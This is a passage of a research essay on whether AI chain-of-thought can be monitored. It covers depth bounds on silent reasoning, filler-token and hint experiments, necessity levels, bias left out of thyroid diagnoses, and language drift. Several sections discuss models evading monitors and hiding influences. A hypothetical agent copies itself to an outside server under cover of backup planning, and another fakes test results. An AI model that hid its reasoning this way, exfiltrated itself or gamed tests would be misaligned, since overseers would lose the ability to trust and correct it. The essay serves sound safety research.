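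Li and colleagues also showed that if the precision of the arithmetic stays fixed, silent transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class below TC⁰ whose gates cannot take a majority vote. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, so no conjecture is needed to conclude that these models cannot solve the cup game silently once it is long enough. The result assumes that the model rounds at every stage of a long sum, which stops it from counting accurately over a long text. Real hardware may be less restrictive.

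In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that every algorithm for a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, points out that the refutation does not make the many results derived from the hypothesis false. The separations that matter for silent reasoning were not among those results, since they concern how deep a circuit must be rather than how long an algorithm must run.

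As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have settled whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ or whether NC equals P. P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), but a proof that P and NP differ would not by itself settle either question about depth. The status of all three questions could change quickly. In November, Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the most important complexity result of the year so far.

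A surprise in the other direction would be worse for the necessity argument. In June 2026 five researchers proved that bipartite matching is in NC, settling a question that had been open since the 1980s (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). Bipartite matching is the problem of pairing off two groups so that everyone gets an acceptable partner. Theorists already had fast parallel methods for it that relied on random choices, so the result wasn't entirely unexpected. Still, people can know a good step-by-step method for decades before anyone finds out how much of the work can be done in parallel.

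Even if NC¹ turned out to equal TC⁰, language models might still be unable to track the cups silently, because the shallow circuit might be enormous or training might never find it. The theorems also concern a fixed model given ever-longer inputs, so they don't give the number of swaps at which any particular model fails, and 1,000 may well be too few to make a model fail.

### A thousand swaps in ten rounds

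The swaps in the cup game can be worked out in a different order from the one in which they happen, although a person who wants to know where the red ball is after swap 400 watches swap 399 first.

Suppose the first swap exchanges cups 1 and 2, and the second exchanges cups 2 and 3. Whatever is under the cups, the two swaps together move the contents of cup 1 to cup 3, of cup 2 to cup 1 and of cup 3 to cup 2. A circuit can work out this combined move without knowing where any ball is. So it can combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and all the other pairs at the same moment. That turns 1,000 swaps into 500 combined moves. It then pairs those up in the same way, and the number of moves left falls as follows:

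$$1000 \to 500 \to 250 \to 125 \to 63 \to 32 \to 16 \to 8 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1.$$

After ten rounds a single move remains, and applying it to the starting arrangement gives the answer. No intermediate arrangement of the balls appears at any point. Combining rearrangements is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference. Addition is associative too, since $(a+b)+c = a+(b+c)$, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues can count a sum of $n$ numbers as only $\log_2 n$ deep.

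If a model needs $c$ layers for each round of regrouping, $L$ layers are enough for about $2^{L/c}$ swaps. A 40-layer model could follow 1,024 swaps at four layers a round, or about a million at two. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* reports that language models trained on this kind of reshuffling learn procedures closely resembling pairwise regrouping. The five-swap limit that forced a model to write 199 arrangements was therefore an assumption made for convenience, and a real model with enough training on the game might write none.

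Regrouping works for the cups because any combination of moves is still one of only 120 rearrangements of the five balls, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every way of combining two moves. Many procedures can't be compressed like this. If each step changes a 100-bit memory in some irregular way, describing the combined effect of two steps without knowing the starting point could require listing a result for each of $2^{100}$ possible memories. The only practical method is to go through the steps in order. A long proof or a plan that depends on how an opponent responds may be closer to this case than to the cups, but nobody has a general way to tell which tasks have a shortcut.

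The same issue affects the measurement of depth. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually runs by updating a hidden state one token at a time, which suggests a depth proportional to the length of the text. Redwood Research rates it only moderately deeper than a transformer because an equivalent parallel calculation exists. This seems right if depth is meant to measure what a model can do that a shallow circuit can't. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that this approach can go too far, because a network might do a lot of serial reasoning even though some clever, shallow circuit could have produced the same outputs. They suggest that practical decisions may have to consider only "natural" or "reasonable" circuits.

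The published figures for existing transformers are upper limits, and a model may not use all the depth it has. A bound of 11,662 means that Gemma 3 27B can't run a silent chain of 12,000 dependent operations, but it doesn't show that the model can silently work through even three steps of a legal argument.

### Irving's objection

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks most depth bounds are far too high to be useful. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his reaction to reports of looping in GPT-6 Astra. Irving had been asking experts in circuit complexity about arguments based on depth bounds, and their shared view so far was that to get much out of one, "you have to bound it *very low*". If the depth is in the hundreds, he wrote, it is "a fake bound". He compared such a bound to a company's announcement that it monitors chains of thought, with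 no error rates given.

The cup game shows why experts would take this view. Ten rounds of regrouping can handle 1,000 swaps, twenty can handle a million, and a hundred can handle more than any model will ever read. For tasks like this, cutting the permitted depth from 1,000 to 500 makes no difference. The limit would have to fall to about ten before it ruled out a game anyone might play.

The post quoting Irving mostly accepts his point. Existing models are more than 100 elementary operations deep, so it takes him to mean hundreds of *layers*, and it finds his conclusion plausible. It cites research on how long a task models can complete without written reasoning. This is usually measured by the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In that research, 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double the horizon. The figure is probably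 imprecise, because it comes from comparing open-weight models that also differed in other ways. If it is roughly right, twice as many layers would make the horizon about six times as long, so Pachocki's assurance that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" would still allow a large increase in silent reasoning.

However, the post expects a looped model to gain more slowly, because running the same layers again should add less than adding new ones. How low a bound must be also depends on what it has to prevent. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of whether models can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. A developer could therefore have some room for extra depth on one kind of task and almost none on another.

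Earlier thresholds were much looser. Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, proposed counting a model as reliant on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. By Roger's count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model could run 250 of them in a row before reaching the threshold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would get a far higher number for GPT-3 because they count every level of a long addition, so depth figures from different authors can't be compared without checking the unit. On Irving's view, a threshold like Roger's is useless as a guarantee.

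Redwood Research doesn't reply to Irving directly, but his objection mostly doesn't apply to the way it uses depth. It asks companies to report a model's depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, and treats the result as a rough indicator of how much silent reasoning to expect. A hundredfold increase would be a warning even if nobody could say which tasks it made possible. The indicator is much less decisive for small changes, but Redwood Research doesn't dismiss them. It says that looping that only doubled the depth would be equivalent to years of growth in ordinary transformers. Irving's objection does rule out concluding that a model can't do a particular harmful task silently just because its depth is limited; establishing that requires testing the model.

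### What models manage in silence

The simplest test has one hidden step. A model can answer the question "In which country was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" by identifying Mary Shelley and then recalling that she was born in England. If it answers with a single word, it has apparently done both steps without writing. But it may have learned to link *Frankenstein* directly to England because the two often appear together in its training data. This possibility made early studies of such "two-hop" questions hard to interpret.

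Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans avoided this problem by training models on invented facts that no other text contained. A model that had learned two invented facts from separate documents couldn't combine them without writing out its reasoning, but it often could when one of the facts was ordinary knowledge. So models can do two-step reasoning silently, but at the time of those experiments they could fail on questions that a child would find easy.

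One explanation is that information only moves up through the layers, so a model may identify Shelley in a middle layer and then need a fact that it can look up only in a lower one. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on questions that models had got wrong. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could process it again, and this often produced the right answer. The model had the information but had found it too late to use. Writing "Mary Shelley" would have had the same effect, because the model would then have processed the name again from layer 1.

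Other researchers have tried giving models more room to compute without letting them write anything relevant. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, inserted filler tokens between the question and the answer. In the main comparison, the filler was always the numbers from 1 to 100 in order, so it could not carry any information about the problem. Ten worked examples with the same filler showed each model the format. One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and the other was to evaluate an expression with five to seven nested operations.

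| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained much more on the arithmetic, rising from 61.7% to 91.7%. However, the researchers could not insert the filler into its reply themselves, and they warn that this may have affected which answers were included in the comparison. The result for Opus 4.5 is more reliable. It gained at least ten points on both tasks from meaningless filler.

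Filler gives a model more positions to compute in parallel, but the longest chain of sequential steps is still one pass through the layers. The gains from filler are therefore compatible with premise 1, and they show how much a model can still do when its depth is limited. They also complicate tests of whether a model needs its written reasoning, because a model that does better with some text before its answer may have needed the extra positions and not the content. Before 2025, experiments had found a benefit from filler only in models trained specifically to use it, but some recent models benefit without that training.

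Extra computation may also not be the whole explanation. Which filler helps depends on the model, the task and the examples in the prompt. Random numbers made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt had no examples, but better when it had ten. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from the question, and the improvement remained. The model can't have been using those positions to work on the problem, so the filler may have helped by shifting the model's attention or the position of the answer. They also trained Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler, by reinforcement learning and by imitation, but this produced no lasting advantage.

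The scores *without* filler may matter more. The small model that Zhu, Wang and Sui trained failed completely at silent multiplication beyond three digits. With no reasoning and no filler, GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% on four-digit multiplication and 23.2% on nested arithmetic, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% and 99.8%. Baherwani and colleagues turned reasoning off through a setting and couldn't control how each company served its model, so outsiders can't rule out some hidden help. If there was none, tasks that GPT-5.2 could do reliably only by writing had become easy for GPT-5.5 to do silently.

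Harder mathematics shows a similar jump. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how well the model solves competition problems without a chain of thought. OpenAI reported the results in Astra's system card. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, meaning it solves about half of the problems that would take a person that long. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes.

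The institute cautions that contamination may have inflated the estimate. Competition problems circulate widely online, and a model trained on some of them could recall a solution while appearing to reason. The institute also had limited time for its tests. Even if Astra's true horizon were half the estimate, it would still be more than four times Sol's.

Looping might explain the increase, but so might better pretraining. On the rule of thumb that 1.3 times the layers doubles the horizon, an 8.6-fold increase would take about 2.3 times as many layers. Redwood Research had independently guessed from public statements that Astra might be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models. The agreement is suggestive, but the rule of thumb is shaky. A human half-hour is also a poor measure of dependent steps, because people spend much of that time trying approaches that fail, while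 a model might recognise the right one immediately or try several at the same time.

Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that training can deepen a model's silent computation at least fivefold beyond earlier measurements, without adding layers. Results like this are lower bounds, because each comes from one method of training or prompting, and a better method may get further. Circuit depth gives upper bounds in the thousands of operations, and the actual limit lies somewhere in the wide gap between these bounds.

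Premise 1 therefore holds for a standard transformer, as long as it claims only that some limit exists. Premise 2 has to be checked separately for each task and model. If a model fails a task without writing and succeeds with it, that is decent evidence that it needed to write, though a different prompt or more training might make the writing unnecessary. The result may also not hold for a later model. A safety case that relied on Sol's inability to solve ten-minute problems without writing would have needed redoing for Astra.

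## Needed for the answer, or needed for what the reader wants to know

A model may need to write to reach its answer, but people who monitor it usually want to know something more specific, such as whether the model cheated or whether a patient's sex affected a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another model that reads the text, can predict a chosen fact about the model's behaviour, called the monitored property. Premise 5 of the necessity argument guarantees only that the reader learns "something true" about the computation, which may not include the monitored property.

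### Telling working from rationalisation

The simplest way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to make it answer immediately. If it gives the same answer as it does after writing at length, it didn't need the writing. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short in this way and also inserted mistakes into it. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's working. The model continued from there, got 6% instead of 7.2%, and chose the wrong option.

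They scored each task by how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where they had cut the text or inserted the mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% → 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
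| Easy school science | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The logic questions are unusual because the model's reasoning often changed its answer but hardly improved its overall accuracy, so the model apparently used text that it didn't need.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserted wrong steps, and found that the answer came to depend on the written reasoning as tasks became harder for the particular model. It made the model continue directly from the wrong step. If researchers instead ask for the answer in a separate turn, the model can go back to the question and work it out again, which makes the written reasoning look less important than it was.

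Another option is to erase the text. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that if the text is replaced with anything that doesn't depend on its content, a transformer's accuracy can't exceed the best that a shallow circuit could achieve on the task, however the model was trained. They call this best accuracy the task's ceiling. They tested the result on small transformers that had to combine long lists of rearrangements of five objects, much like the cup game. The models were always right with their written steps and did no better than chance without them. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, where nobody knows the ceiling, erasing the text lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

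Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens was as bad as erasing everything. He and colleagues explain that the model produces its answer from the finished text in a single pass. By then, the sentences already contain all the long serial work, so their order no longer matters much. None of the paper's theorems requires the text to be faithful or readable.

Researchers can also look inside the model for an answer it has reached but not yet written. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's eventual answer from its hidden states. At each point in the reasoning, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when they forced it to stop, and with the guess of a second model that had read only the text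 so far.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the text monitor caught up much later. When R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe put its confidence in its answer above 90% before it had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times without its confidence changing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictors started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy grew as the text went on. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227, so some of its text on the hard questions was probably for show too.

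A single piece of reasoning can contain both text that produces the answer and text that comes after the answer is settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model typically moves from tentative guesses to a stable, confident answer in one sharp step, often well before it stops writing. Later steps leave the probability of the answer unchanged, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. A monitor that reads the whole text gives equal attention to both parts.

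The text a model needs to reach its answer can also be unsound. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. Telling monitors the correct answer made them much better at catching errors in solutions that reached a wrong answer, but there was no sign that it helped with these 24.

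All these methods test how the text relates to the *answer*. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can pass them and still leave some of the relevant computation out of its text. This possibility has led to a dispute about what "faithful" means. Many experiments give a model a hint and call its reasoning unfaithful if it follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) retests such cases by replacing the whole text with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. That seems reasonable if the question is whether the model used what it wrote, but the text still omits the hint, which a reader may have wanted to know about.

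### Clues that take working out

Monitors do much better when a model has to reason to make use of an influence. In a study described in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the text that it had used the clue.

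Scott Emmons and colleagues had reported a similar result for Google's Gemini models a month earlier. They added hints to multiple-choice science questions. A simple hint gives the letter of the answer. A complex one might give the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C. The Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They chose the option a complex hint pointed to barely more often than they did with no hint, and when they did follow a complex hint, they worked it out in writing.

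In 2026, Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using hints that pointed to wrong answers and only questions that each model could usually get right on its own. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than it gave that same answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points.

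Part of this drop occurred because models that ignored a complex hint had no use of it to conceal. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment can't tell whether models ignored these hints because they couldn't work them out or because they were less inclined to follow them. The cases in which a model did follow a complex hint are more informative, and in those its working was usually visible.

Dhoot also measured how much each model needed written reasoning, by comparing how often it could decode a hint with and without writing. This need depended on the model as much as on the task. Most models had to write out their reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and hint, and had little or no relation to how much the model needed to write. Some of the openness in these experiments therefore comes from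 models' propensity to think out loud, which Dhoot warns could disappear if developers optimised models against monitors.

Another reason for caution about extending these results is that the model uses the hint by working out (X + D) mod 4, so it can hardly write the sum down without revealing the property being monitored, which is whether it used the hint. Many other influences take no working out. A model can detect a patient's sex, or what a user would like to hear, in a single forward pass. OpenAI found very high monitorability on most of its tests but very low monitorability on one about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

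### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues argue in an October 2026 paper that dividing tasks into those that need written reasoning and those that don't is too coarse. They propose four levels, each stricter than the one before. Their running example is a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that checks whether age influenced the diagnosis.

- **Level 0.** The model may not need its text at all. It could have made the diagnosis immediately, and the text may be rationalisation.
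- **Level 1.** The model needs its text to reach the answer, but perhaps not to handle the monitored property. It might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, and then take age into account in one forward pass.
- **Level 2.** The model can't handle the monitored property separately from the text. Age might slightly bias many written steps that are mainly about something else.
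- **Level 3.m.** Handling the monitored property takes at least *m* forward passes in a row that are devoted mainly to it. If *m* is 50, the model has to spend 50 consecutive tokens reasoning primarily about age.

The necessity guarantee puts a task at Level 1. Bürger and colleagues think the experiments with complex hints were very likely at Level 3.m, which would explain why they went so well. Even the definition of Level 3.m doesn't guarantee disclosure, since a model could in principle write unrelated words while it thinks about age. Bürger and colleagues conjecture that reasoning will nonetheless become monitorable once *m* is large enough, except when developers have put training pressure on the text, the model is good at controlling what it writes, or people can't read the text.

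### Measuring an influence that the text leaves out

To test Level 1, Bürger and colleagues need to show that a model required its text *and* that some fact influenced the answer. They compare three probabilities of reaching a particular target answer, such as the correct diagnosis:

- $p_{11}$, with the fact in the prompt and written reasoning,
- $p_{01}$, with the fact removed and written reasoning,
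- $p_{10}$, with the fact in the prompt and no written reasoning.

They count the text as necessary only if $p_{10}$ is below 1%. They measure it by starting the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and reading off the probability of the target answer. A model that would almost never have given this answer directly can't have settled on it before writing. This strict threshold forces them to use hard tasks with many possible answers, where a blind guess would rarely be right.

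The other two probabilities show how much the fact matters. Bürger and colleagues use a quantity that epidemiologists call the excess fraction:

$$R = \frac{p_{11} - p_{01}}{p_{11}},$$

or zero if the fact makes the target answer less likely. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient 1,000 times from the full record and gets it right 600 times. With the patient's sex removed, it gets it right 480 times. Then $p_{11} = 0.60$, $p_{01} = 0.48$ and

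$$R = \frac{0.60 - 0.48}{0.60} = 0.20.$$

The patient's sex contributed to at least 120 of the 600 right answers, or 20%. The true figure could be much higher, because the model might have relied on sex all 600 times and, when it was missing, found enough other evidence to get 480 right. These numbers don't show which 120 runs were affected, so the method can judge a model's reasoning across many runs but not in any single text.

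The monitorability score compares $R$ with $\pi_Z$, the share of right answers whose text uses the fact as a reason:

$$M = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi_Z}{R}\right).$$

If the model used the patient's sex in its written reasoning for 30 of the 600 right answers, $\pi_Z$ is 5% and the score is $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$. The score reaches 1 if the model used the patient's sex in its written reasoning for at least 120 of those answers. A score below 1 means that the model disclosed the influence less often than the influence must have occurred.

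Another language model judged whether each text used a fact or merely repeated it, because many texts open by restating the patient's record. In unclear cases, the researchers counted the fact as used, which raises the score and makes failures harder to find. They also ignored any influence of 8 percentage points or less. They used one batch of 1,000 texts to choose which influences to study and a fresh batch to measure them, so that chance results in the first batch would not distort the score.

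In their score, Bürger and colleagues assume that any systematic influence above their threshold is one of the key factors in the answer, which a monitorable text ought to mention. But a fact might change the answer in many close cases without ever being a main reason for it. They admit that the threshold makes this less likely but can't exclude it. Such a fact would still matter when monitoring for bias.

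### What was missing from the thyroid diagnoses

The clearest results come from Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese reasoning model, on a set of thyroid cases from the 1980s. The model saw 22 facts about each patient and had to choose among ten conditions. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and whether the record contained a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. Both figures are averages over the cases in which the influence passed the threshold and the text was necessary, so they don't apply to thyroid patients in general. In these cases the model almost never gave either fact as a reason in its reasoning, and the scores were close to zero.

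Sex could plausibly matter to a thyroid diagnosis, but the thyroxine query is stranger. In the paper's sample prompts, the patient is listed as *not* having such a query, and it is hard to see what a doctor would conclude from that. A person reading the model's reasoning would be unlikely to think to look for that detail.

One of the printed cases shows how a detail might change a model's diagnosis without the written reasoning showing its influence. A 61-year-old man has a raised level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and a total thyroxine level of 114. Given the full record, Qwen3-8B labeled 114 normal and correctly diagnosed a mild form of thyroid failure in which thyroxine stays normal. When the researchers removed his sex from the record, the model labeled the same 114 "a bit low" and diagnosed a more serious form. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference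 may be due to chance. But if sex did make the difference, a reader could not have learned this from the text. In both runs, the model reasoned mainly about hormone levels, along with the man's current illness and medication. It mentioned that he was male only when it restated the full record at the start.

The results therefore rule out rationalisation as an explanation, but they leave open whether the model needed its text to handle the patient's sex or brought that fact in at the last moment. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took texts the model had written without that fact in the prompt and found the earliest point after which its answer no longer changed. They then put the fact back into the prompt while keeping the text and the hidden states behind it unchanged, so the model had a single forward pass to take the fact into account.

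The resulting change, known as the direct effect, was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. In the invented example, where sex added 12 percentage points, 7% would be less than one point. Most of the influence must therefore have occurred while the model was writing, which puts these failures at Level 2. When the researchers fixed only the words and let the model recompute its hidden states with the fact present, the shares rose only to 8% and 22%. Much of the influence apparently depended on the model writing different words, such as "a bit low" instead of "normal".

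This result is awkward for the necessity argument. The model needed the text to reach its answer, and the influence affected the answer largely through that text, yet a reader still couldn't find the influence there. Premise 3 holds here, and the text states intermediate results in their ordinary meaning, as premise 4 requires. The reader learns how the model interpreted the hormone levels but not why.

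Bürger and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The fact may subtly bias the computation towards one answer. The model may use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges to men and women without mentioning it. Or the model may reason explicitly about the fact in its hidden states while writing about something else. The difference matters to someone worried about deception, because only the last involves a separate line of thought that the text leaves out. The experiments don't distinguish between the three.

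The same model also left out the influence of sex and age on another data set, where it had to choose among 48 diseases. The researchers found failures in all four models they tested, from the Qwen and Gemma families. But the largest had 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have, and all the tasks were harmless. None of the models had been asked to hide anything or had an obvious reason to. The score also doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that listed every fact as influential would get full marks.

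### When the influence needs its own reasoning

Moving an influence towards Level 3.m seems to help, though less than the conjecture might suggest. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant detail to push them towards one option. One such detail was a passing remark that an airline had been criticised for how it treats workers. A monitor, given the exact detail to look for, then read the reasoning and judged whether that detail had played a role.

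In another version, the model had to work out the detail from a chain of facts. For example, Airline A operates under licence from one company, that company hires a second to handle its baggage, and the second was fined for withholding overtime pay. The chains used in the tests were longer, and their links were scattered through the prompt. Duzan and Stickland checked that each model could connect the airline to the fine when it reasoned in writing, and that it mostly failed when it had to reason silently. Chains of six links were long enough to meet this condition for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15 links because they could follow shorter chains silently.

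When the detail had changed the model's choice, the monitor detected its influence in 12% of cases with the plain remark and 51% with the chain. The detection rate rose most for Opus 4.5, from 6% to 76%, and hardly changed for Grok 3 Mini, from 31% to 33%. For the Claude models, the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning, so it may have missed mentions of the detail in the original.

About half of the influences went undetected, even though the models needed their text to find out about the fine. Bürger and colleagues' levels suggest one reason. A model has to write to learn that the airline's contractor withheld pay, but once it knows this, the fact may influence its choice without further writing. In that case, the knowledge is at Level 3.m and the influence only at Level 1. The experiments with complex hints had no such gap, because decoding the hint gave the model its answer.

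According to Yeadon and colleagues, results on the MonitorBench benchmark were worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the reasoning.

### The notebook objection

None of these models was trying to evade monitors. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could, and reported in its system card that Astra did not seem able to conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. OpenAI concluded that the risk of Astra evading monitors might be largely limited to harmful tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

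Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that OpenAI's conclusion doesn't follow. Someone plotting a revolution will find a notebook useful even if they know that the secret police will read it and they can't write in code. They can write down train times and food prices, which help with the plot without revealing it. Similarly, a model may need written reasoning for a harmful task without needing to write anything incriminating. OpenAI's conclusion would hold only if harmful actions required reasoning that a reader could recognise as harmful.

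The way transformers work gives this objection some support. A model has to write down intermediate results because its lower layers can't use them otherwise. But a standing aim can influence each new token without ever being written down, because it is either in the weights, if it comes from training, or in the prompt, which every pass can read. Many of the intermediate results the model does have to write are also useful for innocent purposes.

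Suppose an agent planning a company's backups also has the goal of copying itself to an outside server. To do so, it needs information on which machines have spare capacity, how long a transfer takes and when the network is quiet, all of which it needs for the backups anyway. Bürger and colleagues describe a similar case at Level 1. A model works through a difficult programming task in writing and concludes that it can't solve it honestly. It then fakes success by writing the expected test results into its code, which is simple enough to do without planning it in the text.

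The usual reply is that a model needs to write out detailed reasoning to make an elaborate plan. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a paper about models that conceal their use of hints, argued that the paper had found omissions only where the hidden reasoning was minimal. The commenter hoped that models would have to write down longer reasoning, such as working out that if they comply during training, their developers won't modify them, or planning how to act without getting caught. Such notes are much harder to pass off as something else, because an ordinary backup plan wouldn't include a paragraph on what the security team would fail to notice.

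OpenAI's tests offer some evidence for the reply. Researchers gave Astra a second mathematics problem to solve secretly while it worked on another task. Astra could solve such problems, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. The test favoured the monitor, though, because the monitor had a specific target and, unlike a list of quiet hours on the network, the working for an unrelated problem doesn't belong in the text.

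How well the reply works depends on how much of a harmful plan consists of steps that only the plan's purpose could explain. A quick opportunistic act may have no such steps. A long campaign against people who are paying attention seems more likely to include them, because the plan will go wrong at some point and the model will have to work out what still serves its hidden aim. Even then, the model could write down only its decision, such as to use the second server, and leave out the reason. A monitor that searches for confessions would miss this, while one that checks why an honest agent would have taken each step has a better chance of catching it. But the second monitor will also raise more false alarms, because honest reasoning also contains many unexplained choices.

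We can't determine by analogy how often plans of this kind would be visible in written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues suggest measuring the necessity level of dangerous behaviours directly. They did not attempt this in their own experiments, which all used harmless tasks.

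## Whether needed text must be readable

A model that has to write down its working still has some choice about what the words stand for. In the five-cup game, a model could win while consistently writing "red" for green. It could use any of the 120 ways to match the five colour words to the five balls, only one of which gives the words their ordinary English meanings. The limit on silent computation forces the model to record where the balls are, but not to use the words in their ordinary sense. Premise 4, that the text carries intermediate results in its ordinary meaning, therefore needs other support.

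### Where the ordinary meaning comes from

That support comes from pretraining. A model learns its tokens by predicting human writing, so it starts out with a strong tendency, often called the natural-language prior, to use words as people do. It writes "red" where people would, and its layers process the word accordingly. This makes the habit fairly stable. If a model began to write "red" for the green ball while still reading the word in the usual way, it would lose the game, and training on outcomes would push it back. But the same network writes and reads the words, so both habits could gradually change together.

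Korbak describes it as luck that models reason in natural language rather than opaque vectors, and lists drift away from legible English as one of four threats to monitoring. There is already evidence that models can manage without ordinary prose. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested BabelTele, which compresses a model's input into text that people can't easily read. Models could still answer questions from this text, with a good trade-off between accuracy and length. Under extreme compression, they wrote more reasoning before answering, which offset part of the reduction in length. Reading compressed text is easier than inventing a code and reasoning in it, but the result suggests that models write readable reasoning out of habit.

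### What training on outcomes permits

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does nothing to maintain this habit. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show why with a short piece of algebra. The probability that a model answers question $x$ with $y$ is a sum over all the reasoning texts $z$ it might write first:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

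The reasoning affects the reward only through this sum. If a page of clear English and a page of gibberish lead to the right answer equally often, the model can switch from one to the other without losing reward.

They define language drift as the average divergence between what people would write in response to a question and what the model writes:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

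$P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of human language. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows without limit as the model gives less and less probability to things people write. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper bound under training on outcomes, even if the reward never falls from one stage to the next. Drift is bounded under supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates a fixed collection of texts, because a model that drifted too far would get worse at predicting them. Both theorems concern what training allows, so we can't use them to predict how far any real model will drift.

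By a third theorem, for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to make reasoning at the frontier more monitorable without making the models perform worse. The theorem probably doesn't support this, because their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 70% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of about 0.78 from its answers alone, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of about 2.15, even if both reason in textbook English.

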